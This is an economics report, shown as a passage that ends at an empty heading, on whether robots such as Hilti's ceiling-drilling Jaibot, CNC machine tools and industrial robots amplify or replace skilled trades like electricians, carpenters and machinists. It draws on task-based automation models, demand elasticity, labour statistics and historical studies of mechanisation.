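# Do robots that assist skilled tradespeople amplify their work or replace it? Evidence from power tools, computer-controlled machine tools and industrial robots

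## The question, the trades and the machines

Robots on building sites and in factories drill, mark out, lift, dig and weld, as skilled tradespeople also do. A skilled tradesperson, such as an electrician, carpenter, plumber or machinist, does manual work that takes years of training, often through an apprenticeship. A robot can let such a worker, or a small firm, do more and earn more, but it can also reduce the number of skilled workers customers need to pay.

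One example is the Jaibot, a ceiling-drilling robot made by the tool company Hilti. Electricians hang conduit, cable trays and light fittings from anchors in concrete ceilings, and every anchor needs a hole. ENR's *Hilti's Overhead Drilling Robot Brings Further Automation to the Jobsite* describes overhead drilling as one of the most strenuous tasks in the building trades. According to Hilti, a contractor uploads the hole positions from a digital building plan, and a worker loads the job file on a tablet and positions the robot with a total station, a surveying instrument that tracks where the drill is. The worker drives the robot from spot to spot by remote control, and according to Construction Equipment it drills every hole within reach automatically. Hilti's product manager, Julia Zanona, said in Building Design+Construction that the robot takes over the most exhausting tasks while working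 alongside the installation team. All of this comes from Hilti or rests on its announcements, so it is good evidence of the robot's purpose but not of how much time it saves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an electrician takes 40 hours to wire one floor of an office building, including 10 hours of drilling. With the robot, the drilling takes only 2 hours of the electrician's attention, and the electrician wires while the robot does the rest. The floor now takes 32 hours of the electrician's time, so output per hour rises by 25 percent (40 ÷ 32 = 1.25). But if local builders order 100 floors a year with or without the robot, the work available falls from 4,000 hours to 3,200. If each electrician works 1,600 hours a year, the same robot that makes each one more productive also reduces the number needed from two and a half to two.

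For the hours to return to 4,000, builders would have to order 125 floors. Whether the hours recover depends on how far the saving lowers the price, how many more floors builders order at that price, and how much new work, such as preparing drilling files, the robot creates.

In this report, a machine *amplifies* a trade when it raises what a skilled worker produces and total demand for the trade's hours holds or grows, with no drop in hourly pay. It *substitutes* for a trade when it takes over work and, as a result, total demand for the trade's hours or its hourly pay falls. In the example, the robot substitutes for electricians if builders order 100 floors, and amplifies them if builders order 125 or more and hourly pay has not dropped. The robot does the same drilling on each floor in both cases, so nobody can settle the question by inspecting it.

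### Four levels and three outcomes

The answer can differ for the task, the worker, the firm and the whole trade. A drilling robot is designed to take over hours of drilling, but this can affect workers on the same crew differently. An electrician who spends the freed hours on wiring may become more valuable to the contractor, while a helper who spent most of the week drilling may lose that work. Hours can also move between occupations. Construction Equipment repeats Hilti's claim that the robot requires no expert skills. If a contractor gives the remote control to a labourer, electricians lose the drilling hours even though the crew is no smaller.

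A firm with a robot can bid lower, win more work and hire. If that extra work would otherwise have gone to a rival, the rival needs fewer people. Economists call this business stealing. Here, "competitor effect" has a broader meaning: any change in sales or employment at rival firms when one firm automates. A contractor who reports that "we bought the robot and took on two more electricians" may be right about the firm, but that doesn't show whether the trade gained or lost jobs. Finding out requires adding up employment at every firm, including the ones that shrank or closed.

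Output per hour, employment and earnings also need to be considered separately. In the example with 100 floors, output per hour rises by 25 percent, employment falls by 20 percent, and hourly pay could rise or fall. An employee earns a wage for each hour worked, while a self-employed electrician earns what is left of the receipts after paying for materials, a van and, in this case, a robot. An owner can therefore profit from a machine while wages in the trade stagnate.

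### The trades and their firms

The figures below on these occupations are for the United States and come from the *Electricians*, *Carpenters* and *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* pages of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations.

| | Electricians | Carpenters | Machinists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 2025 | 821,000 | 889,700 | 288,300 |
| Median annual pay, May 2025 | $63,190 | $60,580 | $58,750 |
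| Self-employed | 7% (about 57,000) | 25% (about 222,000) | no figure given |
| Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 | +9% | +4% | +1% |

All three trades pay more than the median for all occupations, $50,980. The pay figures exclude the self-employed, who make up a quarter of carpenters and include many of those who would own a robot as well as work with it.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projections already include assumptions about automation, so they cannot serve as evidence that machines reduce the need for a trade. The Bureau expects little growth in machinist jobs because better computer-controlled machines and automatic loaders will make each machinist more efficient. It expects jobs for tool and die makers, who build the precision tools and moulds that factories use, to fall by 9 percent. It also expects factory-made walls and roofs to hold down demand for carpenters. For electricians,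 it expects mainly new work from data centres and a larger power grid.

Most building tradespeople who are not self-employed work for specialty trade contractors, firms that do one part of a building, such as the wiring, plumbing or concrete, usually as subcontractors. These contractors had about 5.27 million employees in July 2026 and about 599,000 private establishments in late 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Specialty Trade Contractors*. That is roughly nine people per establishment. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses* showed that 91.4 percent of specialty contracting firms had fewer than 20 employees in 2005. That share has probably changed little since then, because the share for construction as a whole was 91.9 percent in 2005 and, based on counts in the U.S. Small Business Administration's *2025 Small Business Profile* (2025), about 92 percent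 in 2022.

Electrical contracting firms are also mostly small. IEC's *Economic Impact of Merit Shop Electrical Contractors* (2026), a study for a trade association of mostly non-union firms, estimates that 84,903 electrical contracting firms employed about 548,000 electricians in 2025, an average of six to seven each. In California, 63 percent of these firms had fewer than five employees and 91 percent had fewer than 20.

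Most workers, though, are in larger firms. NCCER's *Construction Employment and Payroll Spending* (2026), a fact sheet based on Census figures for 2023, shows about 35 percent of construction employees in establishments with fewer than 20 people. Risk & Insurance's *Small Construction Firms Account for Half of Industry Fatalities* (2026) gives a similar share, 36.5 percent, from a bulletin by the construction safety centre CPWR. So a finding about small contractors covers about nine firms in ten but little more than a third of employees. A robot that only larger contractors can afford could still reach most of the workforce.

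The smallest businesses have no employees. The National Association of Home Builders' *Most Home Builders are Small Businesses* (2025) counts more than 1.9 million of them in the specialty trades in 2022, 79 percent of all specialty trade businesses. Their receipts averaged under $70,000 a year before costs, and together they took 9 percent of the specialty trades' revenue. The count comes largely from tax records and can include sidelines, so it isn't directly comparable with the self-employed shares in the table. The low receipts still suggest that a typical one-person business has little money to spend on machinery.

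Training and licensing affect how quickly a trade can grow when demand rises. Most electricians learn through a four- or five-year apprenticeship, and each year typically includes 2,000 hours of paid, supervised work as well as classes. Graduates become journey workers, who may work alone. Most states also require electricians to pass a test and hold a licence. IEC estimates that about 135,000 people were in electrician apprenticeships in 2025, some 49,000 of whom had started that year. Carpenters and machinists face lower formal barriers. They learn on the job or through apprenticeships, and the Bureau's pages list no compulsory trade licence for either. If robots made wiring cheaper and demand jumped, new recruits would take several years to qualify, so the first effect might well be higher pay and longer hours for existing electricians. If demand fell, contractors could take on fewer apprentices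 without dismissing anyone, so the decline could stay hidden for a while. Apprentice carpenters often begin with simple measuring and cutting, the sort of work a machine can take over early.

### What each machine takes over

A tradesperson drilling into concrete supplies the force that drives the bit and the guidance that keeps it in the right place, at the right angle and depth. The job also requires planning beforehand, to decide where the holes go and in what order to drill them. It takes judgment throughout, to notice that a duct is in the way or that the bit has struck steel, and to decide what to do about it. Machines differ in how much of this they take over.

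A portable power tool, such as a drill, circular saw or nail gun, supplies force that would otherwise come from the worker's arm. The worker still holds the tool, steers it and decides where to use it. The work stops when the worker puts the tool down, so one person can run only one at a time, however powerful it is.

A CNC machine takes over guidance as well. Numerical control (NC) means steering a machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, by a stored program instead of by hand, and CNC is NC run by a computer. The program sets the cutting tool's path, its speed and the rate at which it advances, and the machine makes every cut. Machinists still align and secure the workpiece, fit and adjust the cutting tools, watch the machine run and check the finished part. The machine can leave them with more planning than before or almost none, depending on who writes the program. In some shops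 the machinist writes it, and in others a specialist programmer converts the design into instructions and the machinist only runs them.

An industrial robot is a programmable arm with several axes of movement, which factories use for work such as welding, handling and assembly. Like a CNC machine, it supplies force and guidance, but it can also carry parts and reach around them, while a machine tool only cuts. Engineers or technicians do the planning when they program it. Fixtures and conveyors present each part in the same position every time, which removes much of the need for judgment on the spot. People still set up the robot, supply it with parts, repair it and deal with whatever does not fit.

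A mobile site robot has no such help, because a building under construction changes daily and the robot has to go to the work. The Jaibot supplies the force, guides the drill and marks out the holes, which otherwise have to be measured and drawn on the ceiling. A designer or the contractor's office does the planning in the digital building model. The worker on site chooses where to park the robot and has to notice when the model differs from the real ceiling. Factory and site machines overlap. ABB's *Autonomous drilling robot debut* describes a pilot in which the lift maker Schindler used an ABB industrial robot to drill anchor holes inside lift shafts. Shafts are a natural place to try a factory arm because they are among the more repetitive spaces in a building.

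A robot fleet is several robots that one person or a small crew assigns, supervises and corrects. With a fleet, the worker's attention limits output. If each robot needs ten minutes of help an hour (another invented figure), one person can keep six running and do nothing else, or keep three running and spend half of each hour wiring. Fewer stoppages would let the same person run more robots. That would raise output per hour, so customers would have to order even more work to keep the trade's hours from falling.

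### Why several kinds of evidence are needed

There is no long record yet of tradespeople working with fleets of robots. Hilti presented its first construction robot, the Jaibot, in October 2020 (liechtenstein.li, *Hilti construction robot for demanding tasks*, 2020). The six years since then are little more than the length of one electrician's apprenticeship, which is too short to see whether contractors train fewer people or whether cheaper installation leads to more building.

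Older machines have longer records, but each differs from a site robot in an important way. Tradespeople have used power tools for generations, but the worker still guides the tool. Numerically controlled machine tools guide themselves, but they operate in a workshop where the material comes to the machine. The largest statistical studies are of industrial robots, and most people who work near those are factory production workers, whose jobs have little in common with an electrician's.

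The methods also measure effects at different levels. A trial on a building site can measure how long it takes to drill a ceiling, but not how the contractor's competitors changed their hiring. Researchers can measure hiring by comparing firms that bought robots with firms that didn't, but they may count jobs taken from competitors as jobs created. Industry totals include those competitors, but combine electricians with all other employees. Records that follow individual workers can show what happened to the pay of people already in a trade, but not what happened to people who were never hired as apprentices.

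## What economic theory predicts

The drilling robot in the earlier example reduced the electrician hours needed on each floor, but it also made each floor cheaper to wire. Economists often analyse such cases with a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks done by either people or machines. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out an influential version, in which automation can help or harm workers depending on conditions the model specifies.

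### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange an industry's tasks in a line, from those best suited to machines to those best suited to people. Machines do every task up to a certain point, and people do the rest. Automation moves that point toward the human end, and new kinds of work extend the line at that end.

What employers spend on labour in total, the wage bill, then follows from an identity:

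wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is what an industry earns from sales after paying for materials and other purchases, and the labour share is the part of it that goes to workers. When a machine takes over a task, the labour share falls (the displacement effect). Automation also lowers costs, so customers buy more and value added grows (the productivity effect). When people take on new tasks, the labour share rises again (the new-task effect).

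Suppose, again with invented numbers, that workers in electrical contracting receive 60 cents of each dollar of value added, and robots reduce this to 50 cents. The wage bill stays the same if value added grows by 20 percent, falls by about 8 percent if it grows by 10 percent, and rises by about 8 percent if it grows by 30 percent. If the robots also create work that brings the labour share back up to 55 cents, growth of about 9 percent keeps the wage bill the same.

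The sum of the three effects can therefore be positive or negative, and it is more likely to be negative when the machine saves little money. A robot that costs only slightly less than an electrician takes over the electrician's hours on a task but barely lowers the price. Restrepo (2025), in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, calculates the gain in productivity as the workers' share of the economy's income, times the share of their tasks that machines take over, times the cost saving on those tasks. By the same formula, if electricians' pay makes up half of a contractor's costs and robots do 40 percent of the electricians' work at 30 percent lower cost, the contractor's productivity rises by only 6 percent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3). For the United States, Restrepo estimates that the average worker lost 15 percent of their tasks to computer-driven automation between 1980 and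 2016. If the machines cut the cost of those tasks by 30 percent, this automation raised productivity by only 4 percent.

New tasks can offset much of this. Acemoglu and Restrepo list machinists among the occupations that new technology created in the nineteenth century, and report that about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. New work also tends to pay a premium because few people have the skills for it, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of research by the economist David Autor and colleagues. But a trade benefits only if its own members do the new work. If designers in the contractor's office prepare the drilling files, the labour share recovers, but electricians don't regain their lost hours.

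The wage bill can change through hours or hourly pay, and Acemoglu and Restrepo don't model how a change divides between them. The division depends largely on how easily people can enter and leave the trade. In Restrepo's account, displaced workers compete for other people's tasks, which spreads the loss across occupations. Licensing restricts that movement. It shields electricians from competition by displaced carpenters but makes it harder for displaced electricians to enter another licensed trade, so more of any gain or loss probably stays within the trade.

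### How much more work customers would have to order

The size of the productivity effect depends largely on how much more customers buy when prices fall. In *Automation and jobs*, Bessen (2019) used two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries to study why their employment grew along with productivity for a century or more and then declined. Bessen attributes this to changes in the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. At first demand was highly elastic, so lower prices brought in enough new sales to create jobs. Later, customers had most of what they wanted, so lower prices no longer increased sales enough to prevent job losses.

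In *Automation and jobs*, a shorter account on VoxEU, Bessen explains why this pattern may be common. When a product is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most. As the price falls, more uses become worthwhile, until few are left to add. Bessen (2018) estimated elasticities of 2.13 to 6.77 early in the three industries' histories and 0.02 to 0.16 more than a century later.

If a job takes an electrician 10 hours and robots take over 4 of them, the electrician spends 6 hours on each job. Customers would then have to order 10/6 times as many jobs, an increase of 67 percent, to keep electricians' total hours the same. The table shows the elasticity of demand this requires if hourly pay stays the same and contractors pass the whole saving on to customers.

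| What makes up the original price | Cost of the robot | Fall in price | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | Nothing | 40% | 1.0 |
| Half labour, half other costs | Nothing | 20% | 2.3 |
| Half labour, half other costs | A quarter of the labour it saves | 15% | 3.1 |

An elasticity describes a small change in price, so the calculation treats a large fall as a series of small ones. The required elasticity is ln(10/6) divided by ln(old price/new price). In the second case, that is 0.511 ÷ 0.223, or about 2.3.

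A common rule of thumb is that automation increases employment when the elasticity of demand is above 1. In this example, the rule holds only if labour makes up the whole price. Cable and fittings cost the same with or without a robot, so the price falls by a smaller percentage than the labour cost. The required elasticity also rises as robots do more of the work. If a fleet took over 8 of the 10 hours, customers would have to order five times as many jobs to keep total hours of human work the same. With labour at half the price and free robots, that would take an elasticity of about 3.2 instead of 2.3. The highest of Bessen's early elasticities is above all of these thresholds, but his late ones are below them.

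Demand for one trade's work in a new building is probably far less elastic than demand for cloth or cars once was. Economists call the demand for electricians a derived demand because it follows from developers' orders for whole buildings. Suppose electrical work makes up 10 percent of a building's price, and labour makes up half of that. A free robot that saves 40 percent of the electrical labour then lowers the building's price by 2 percent. If the elasticity of demand for buildings is 1, developers order about 2 percent more of them, and electrician hours still fall by about 39 percent. For hours to return to their original level, the elasticity would have to be around 25.

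This could turn out better for electricians in two ways. If wiring were cheaper, designers might put more of it in each building, for example to supply extra sockets, sensors and car chargers. Robots might also help every trade at once. If labour is half of a building's price and robots save 40 percent of that labour, the building becomes 20 percent cheaper and the elasticity needed drops back to 2.3.

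Repairs and retrofits may differ because the customer buys the electrician's work directly. A homeowner who has put off installing a car charger may go ahead if the quote falls by a fifth. Demand for urgent repairs responds less to price, since people with a dead circuit will pay a lot to fix it and a low price won't lead them to order a second repair. A ceiling-drilling robot is better suited to large, repetitive new buildings than to occupied houses, so it may save the most labour where demand responds least to price.

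### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

According to the bottleneck argument, a robot can change the value of an hour of wiring, which the elasticity example assumes is fixed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which every step has to go well for the product to be worth anything. He called this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so if one task has a quality of zero, the whole product is worthless. Electrical work is partly like this, because a perfectly drilled ceiling is of little use if the connections at the panel are faulty.

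Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When machines take over some of the tasks, the worker can spend longer on each of the others and do them better. This raises the value of the whole product, and the worker's income can rise.

The newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the model. A worker with h hours and n tasks spends h/n hours on each and achieves quality a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. Output is this quality multiplied by itself n times. If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, each remaining task gets h/(n − k) hours, and output becomes

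θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Output rises if the machine matches the worker's old quality, and it can rise even if the machine is somewhat worse. The minimum machine quality needed, as a fraction of the worker's old quality, is ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k), where n is the number of tasks and k is the number automated. With 4 of 10 tasks automated, the minimum is about 46 percent.

These figures don't apply directly to a building site. If the machine fully matched the worker, output in this example would rise 21-fold, because the model assumes that spending two-thirds more time on a task makes it two-thirds better. A correctly made electrical connection hardly improves with extra time, though a badly placed hole can force the crew to redo part of the ceiling. An electrician is more likely to use the freed hours to do more jobs than to do each one better, in which case the outcome again depends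 on demand.

The argument also fails when tasks don't affect one another. If a contractor can hand the drilling to a separate crew with no effect on the wiring, automating the drilling doesn't make the electrician's remaining hours more productive. The argument also weakens as fewer tasks remain. A job with 20 tasks still needs a person after a machine takes over one of them. When only one task is left, automating it saves the whole wage, so the firm has a much stronger reason to pay for the machine.

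A trade could benefit from automation for years and then lose work quickly. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so firms may adopt several machines together even if the technology improves gradually. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, has a related result for tasks that teach workers something useful for the rest of the job. For example, an electrician who marks out a ceiling by hand learns where the ducts and beams are, which helps when routing cable. Automating the first few tasks in a group of such tasks may add little output because workers keep doing some of them anyway. The larger gain comes when machines take over the rest of the group.

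In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a model of the whole economy shows the wage bill rising to a peak and then falling as machines take over more tasks, although output continues to grow. A worker's bargaining position may weaken before the wage bill falls. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* notes that once full automation becomes a credible option, the firm has a better alternative to employing the worker, even though the worker may be contributing more than ever.

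### Whether the machine takes the simple or the expert tasks

Pay also depends on how many other people could do the tasks that machines leave to workers. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models this by assuming that workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines can't. The most expert remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

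If machines take over an occupation's simpler tasks, workers spend more of their time on the expert ones. Pay rises, but the occupation stays closed to people without the expertise, and its employment falls relative to other occupations. If machines take over the expert tasks, less-trained people can enter, so employment grows and pay falls.

Two clerical occupations illustrate the difference. Computers took over much of accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with more problem solving. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. For stock and inventory clerks, computers removed the more expert tasks, such as checking stock against records, and left counting and shelving. Their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their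 hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations. They compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018, matching tasks by meaning to find which had disappeared and which were new. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong mainly to one field, such as "conduit". On this scale, electricians are 0.91 standard deviations above average, and carpenters are almost exactly average.

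When the expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by 0.1 standard deviations, pay per worker rose by about 1.8 percent and employment fell by about 5.1 percent. These estimates compare occupations within the same broad group and hold the number of tasks constant. Separately, an occupation that gained 10 percent more tasks had about 3.3 percent higher pay and 14 percent higher employment. Together, the expertise estimates imply that removing simple tasks raises pay per worker but lowers the occupation's total pay by about 3 percent, which benefits the workers who remain but doesn't amplify the trade as a whole.

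Tasks can change for many reasons, so Autor and Thompson also looked at routine tasks, which follow set procedures and which computers and machines took over in large numbers. They calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if all its routine tasks from 1977 disappeared. Pay fell in occupations where this would have lowered average expertise and rose where it would have raised it, as the model predicts.

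The employment evidence from this test is weaker. The full sample showed no clear effect, and a strong one appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations in which employment had collapsed. One of the four was lathe, milling and turning machine operatives, who do similar work to machinists. The model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that no machine can do, and Autor and Thompson accept that these four occupations run counter to it.

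There are other reasons to be careful when applying the estimates to the trades. The model assumes elastic demand, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment may instead have fallen because customers didn't want much more of what the workers produced. They also couldn't tell how much of the change in pay came from raises for existing workers and how much from changes in who does the job. Within construction and mechanical occupations, one standard deviation more expertise is associated with only about 8 percent higher pay, compared with about 36 percent across all occupations in 2018.

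Still, the distinction helps in thinking about an electrician's work. Overhead drilling is one of the simpler tasks, so a robot that takes it over leaves electricians with more wiring, testing and problem solving. The model therefore predicts higher pay for electricians and fewer openings for people who can only drill. Wire pulling is harder to classify. Autor and Thompson cite threading cable through conduits as a task with expert vocabulary, but much of it is physical effort that a helper can share. A machine that did only the pulling would probably have a similar effect to the drilling robot.

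Fault finding is among electricians' most expert tasks. They have to work out from the symptoms why a circuit has failed, sometimes in an old building without reliable drawings. If a device could locate the fault and specify the repair, a person with less training could carry it out, and the model predicts lower pay and easier entry. Making sure that an installation meets the electrical safety code also takes expertise. In the model, the barrier to entry disappears as soon as a machine can do the task, but a licensing requirement stays until legislators change it. Software that checked every circuit against the code would therefore not by itself let unlicensed people do the work.

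Robots that drill, mark out and lift should therefore help qualified workers more than people trying to enter the trade. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that protecting the top job can eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task. If a rule required a licensed electrician to operate the drilling robot, for example, the helper would lose that work to the electrician. This could become a problem for electricians too, since apprentices learn partly by doing simple tasks. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, raises the same concern about AI, asking whether people can develop judgment without doing the grunt work.

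### Who keeps the gain

A tradesperson who uses a robot may get none of the money it saves. Suppose a customer pays $1,000 for the job in the elasticity example, with $500 covering 10 hours of an electrician's time at $50 an hour and $500 covering materials and other costs. The robot saves 4 hours, worth $200, and costs $50 to rent, which leaves a gain of $150. The table shows what happens if one party gets the whole $150.

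| Who keeps the gain | Price of the job | Electrician's hourly pay | Robot rental | Owner's extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | $1,000 | $50 | $50 | $150 |
| Customer | $850 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Electrician | $1,000 | $75 | $50 | $0 |
| Robot supplier | $1,000 | $50 | $200 | $0 |

The owner gains most while few competitors have the robot. Other contractors still need 10 hours for the job and can't charge much less than $1,000, so the owner can charge almost as much as they do. Once they all rent the same machine, they undercut one another and the price falls towards $850. Competition passes the gain to customers more quickly when many firms bid for the same work and the robot is easy to get.

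Electricians can claim a larger share of the gains when contractors struggle to hire enough of them. Licensing and long apprenticeships help electricians by slowing the arrival of new workers. But they don't stop licensed contractors from competing with each other on price, and they protect pay only for work that legally requires a licence.

The robot supplier's share depends on how much competition it faces. A contractor with no alternative machine would pay up to $200, the full value of the labour saved, while competition among several suppliers would push the rental down towards the cost of providing the robot. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) describes another source of supplier power, in a model where workers care about whether a machine could replace them. A developer there may profit from publicly demonstrating its machine before licensing it, because the demonstration makes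 the human alternative less valuable.

Only a lower price gives customers a reason to order more jobs. In the other three cases the price stays at $1,000, so if orders stay the same, the trade's hours fall by 40 percent. Even an electrician whose pay rises to $75 an hour earns $450 from the job instead of $500. A trade with a backlog is an exception, because workers can spend the freed hours on jobs for customers already waiting at the current price, whoever keeps the gain.

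A self-employed electrician is both owner and worker. Without the robot, the electrician earns $50 an hour on the job. The first to rent one earns $75 an hour and has 4 hours left for other work, if there are customers. Once competitors catch up and the price of the job falls to $850, electricians who use the robot are back to $50 an hour. Those who still do the whole job by hand earn $35, so renting the robot has become a way to avoid earning less.

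## Histories of hand trades, power tools and new building materials

In the nineteenth century, factories with powered machines undercut shoemakers, blacksmiths and other artisans. In 1894 the US Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how machines were affecting workers and costs. His office published the results in 1899 as the Hand and Machine Labor study, which is still one of the most detailed records of how a trade's tasks change when it adopts machines.

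### Hand and machine labour in 1899

Wright's agents looked for pairs of producers that made the same narrowly defined product, one by hand and the other by machine. For each producer, they listed every task in order, with the tools, the source of power, the workers and the time taken. They then scaled the times to the same quantity of goods. For example, they matched a shoemaker making a single pair of men's laced shoes with a factory making 1,500 pairs, and calculated how long each would need to make 100 pairs.

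The tables were too complicated for Wright's own statisticians to add up. *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) digitised the tables and analysed 610 pairs of manufacturers, covering about 7,200 hand tasks and 12,500 machine tasks. On average, machine production took about one-seventh as long as hand production.

Two-thirds of the hand tasks had a single direct counterpart in the factory, which took 18 percent as long on average. Steam power explains part of this time saving. Its use was associated with a 57 to 68 percent cut in a task's time, depending on whether the calculation adjusts for how long the task took by hand. But fewer than half of these factory tasks used steam, and in a later paper Atack and colleagues attribute only about a third of the average time saving to powered machinery. Dividing the work more finely also mattered,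 as the typical factory worker repeated just one of the listed tasks.

Only 4 percent of hand tasks, taking 3 percent of the time, had no counterpart in the factory. New tasks made up a third of factory tasks and 16 percent of factory time. They included tending the steam engine, supervising, inspecting and packing.

Atack and colleagues conclude that the new tasks more than made up for the old ones that disappeared, because their share of production time was five times as large. However, the new tasks' share is of a much smaller total. If a product took 100 hours by hand, the abandoned tasks took about 3 of them. The factory needed about 14 hours, and the new tasks took 16 percent of that, or just over 2 hours. For each unit of output, the new tasks therefore added fewer hours than the abandoned tasks had taken, and the factory saved another 80 or so hours on the remaining tasks. Total hours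 could stay the same only if output rose about sevenfold.

Manufacturing employment grew enormously over the century, which suggests that output rose by more than enough to offset the labour that machines saved. But artisans did not necessarily benefit, and machines replaced blacksmiths even while manufacturing as a whole was hiring. Blacksmiths had made ploughs, rakes and wagon parts in towns all over the country. Once specialised factories made these goods, blacksmiths' shops either turned to repairs or closed, and by the end of the century the manufacturing census had stopped counting blacksmithing as an industry.

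Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, examine the older view that factories replaced craft workers with semi-skilled machine operatives, unskilled workers and a smaller number of mechanics. They find that powered machinery reduced the skill that production required, but according to the working-paper version it explains only 7 to 15 percent of the decline. Other features of the factory would have to explain most of the rest. An employer who splits a craft into separate jobs can reduce the need for all-round craft workers without buying much machinery.

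The agents didn't choose their producers at random, and they collected no product prices, so nobody can use the study to calculate how much more customers bought as costs fell. Some hand trades had already disappeared from the area, so the agents had to use old records or, in 13 cases, find hand producers overseas.

### Electric motors and the size of a workshop

Steam power favoured large workshops. A single engine usually turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The boiler needed fuel and someone to tend it, even if only one machine was running. If the engine and its attendant cost $6 a day (an invented figure), a shop with three machines would pay $2 a machine, while a factory with 30 would pay 20 cents.

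Once each machine had its own electric motor and a power company supplied the current, a shop no longer needed the engine, the shaft or the attendant. It could buy one motor at a time and pay for power only when a machine was running. This greatly narrowed the difference in power cost per machine between small and large shops. Large factories kept other advantages, such as a finer division of labour, but small shops could now run powered machines at a reasonable cost.

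Small firms weren't always the first to benefit. Damron (2025) reports in *Gains from Factory Electrification* that electricity's share of the power used in US manufacturing grew from 10 percent in 1900 to 80 percent in 1930. In North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, factories were more likely to electrify if they were near a hydroelectric plant or were incorporated. Damron takes the link with incorporation as a sign that some owners couldn't raise the money. Factories that electrified increased their output relative to those that didn't. Average wages rose, but skilled workers gained more than others and the labour share fell.

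Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *New Technologies, Productivity, and Jobs*, studied how electrification affected jobs across US manufacturing from 1890 to 1940. They compared industries that had used a lot of energy before electricity with industries that had used little, at different distances from early hydroelectric plants. Output per worker rose quickly where electricity arrived. In the current version of the paper, they find that employment grew along with output in local industries where firms had initially been small, but that where firms had been large, productivity rose and employment didn't.

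One possible reason is that competition forced small firms to pass their savings on to customers, while a few large firms could keep prices up. The result is encouraging for trades made up mostly of small contractors. But it covers whole local industries, so it doesn't show that the small firms themselves did the hiring. Also, factories could sell to distant customers, while an electrical contractor depends on nearby construction.

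Electricity also changed which skills employers wanted. Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, used data on the tasks in each occupation and found that demand shifted from the middle of the skill range towards both ends. Employers wanted more clerical, numerical, planning and people skills relative to manual ones. In the middle, relative demand fell for jobs that depended on dexterity, a large part of what a skilled tradesperson offers. Gray estimated only relative demand, so the number of people in these jobs could still have grown.

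### Better equipment on building sites

Construction has no equivalent of the 1899 study, but it does have estimating manuals, which contractors use to work out how many hours a job should take. *Long-Term Impact of Equipment Technology on Labor Productivity* (Goodrum and Haas, 2004) compared the manuals' entries for 200 building activities in 1976 and 1998, and recorded how the equipment for each activity had changed. The table gives the average rise in output per hour reported in *Technical Change and Its Impact on Construction Productivity* (Goodrum), with the number of activities in brackets.

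| Change in equipment | Activities with the change | Activities without it |
|---|---|---|
| More power | 40% (151) | 4% (49) |
| More control by the machine | 47% (99) | 15% (101) |
| Wider range of functions | 52% (94) | 14% (106) |
| More information for the operator | 56% (56) | 21% (144) |
| Easier on the body | 35% (109) | 26% (91) |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. The changes often came together; a new excavator, for example, might be more powerful, more precise and able to dig deeper. When Goodrum analysed them jointly, only control was clearly linked to both output per hour and output per dollar spent on labour and equipment. It was associated with an extra gain of about 19 percentage points in output per hour. This matters for robots because they take over control as well as supplying force.

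The gains varied widely by type of work. According to the manuals, output per hour rose between 1976 and 1998 by 84 percent in site work, such as digging and grading, but by only 8 percent in wood and plastics, which includes much of carpentry. In electrical work it rose by just 0.2 percent, even though electricians had better drills in 1998 than in 1976.

Haas, Borcherding and colleagues (1999), in *U.S. Construction Labor Productivity Trends, 1970-1998*, found that daily output in soil compaction rose by 260 percent in the mid-1980s, when manufacturers added vibration to the rollers. The machine cost 40 percent more per day, but the equipment cost per cubic yard fell by 60 percent and the labour cost by 75 percent. Each roller still needed one operator, so contractors needed fewer operator hours unless they compacted at least 3.6 times as much soil.

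Machines can also raise the skill a job requires. According to a history of earthmoving that Goodrum cites, unskilled labourers with horses or mules did most of the work in the 1930s, under a few skilled supervisors. By the 1950s, skilled operators ran powered machines with occasional unskilled help. The machines had mostly replaced labourers and animals, and operating them had become a new trade.

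Estimating manuals are a rough guide to actual work. Contractors who supply the figures don't have to build anything at the rates they quote, and the publishers don't explain how they update them. The entry for hanging acoustic ceiling tiles fell by about half in the early 1980s and then rose roughly fivefold by the end of the decade. Laser levels may have helped, but no tool is likely to explain both changes. Goodrum and Haas also could only compare activities listed in both years, so their comparison omits any that a new material had made obsolete.

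### Why measured productivity fell anyway

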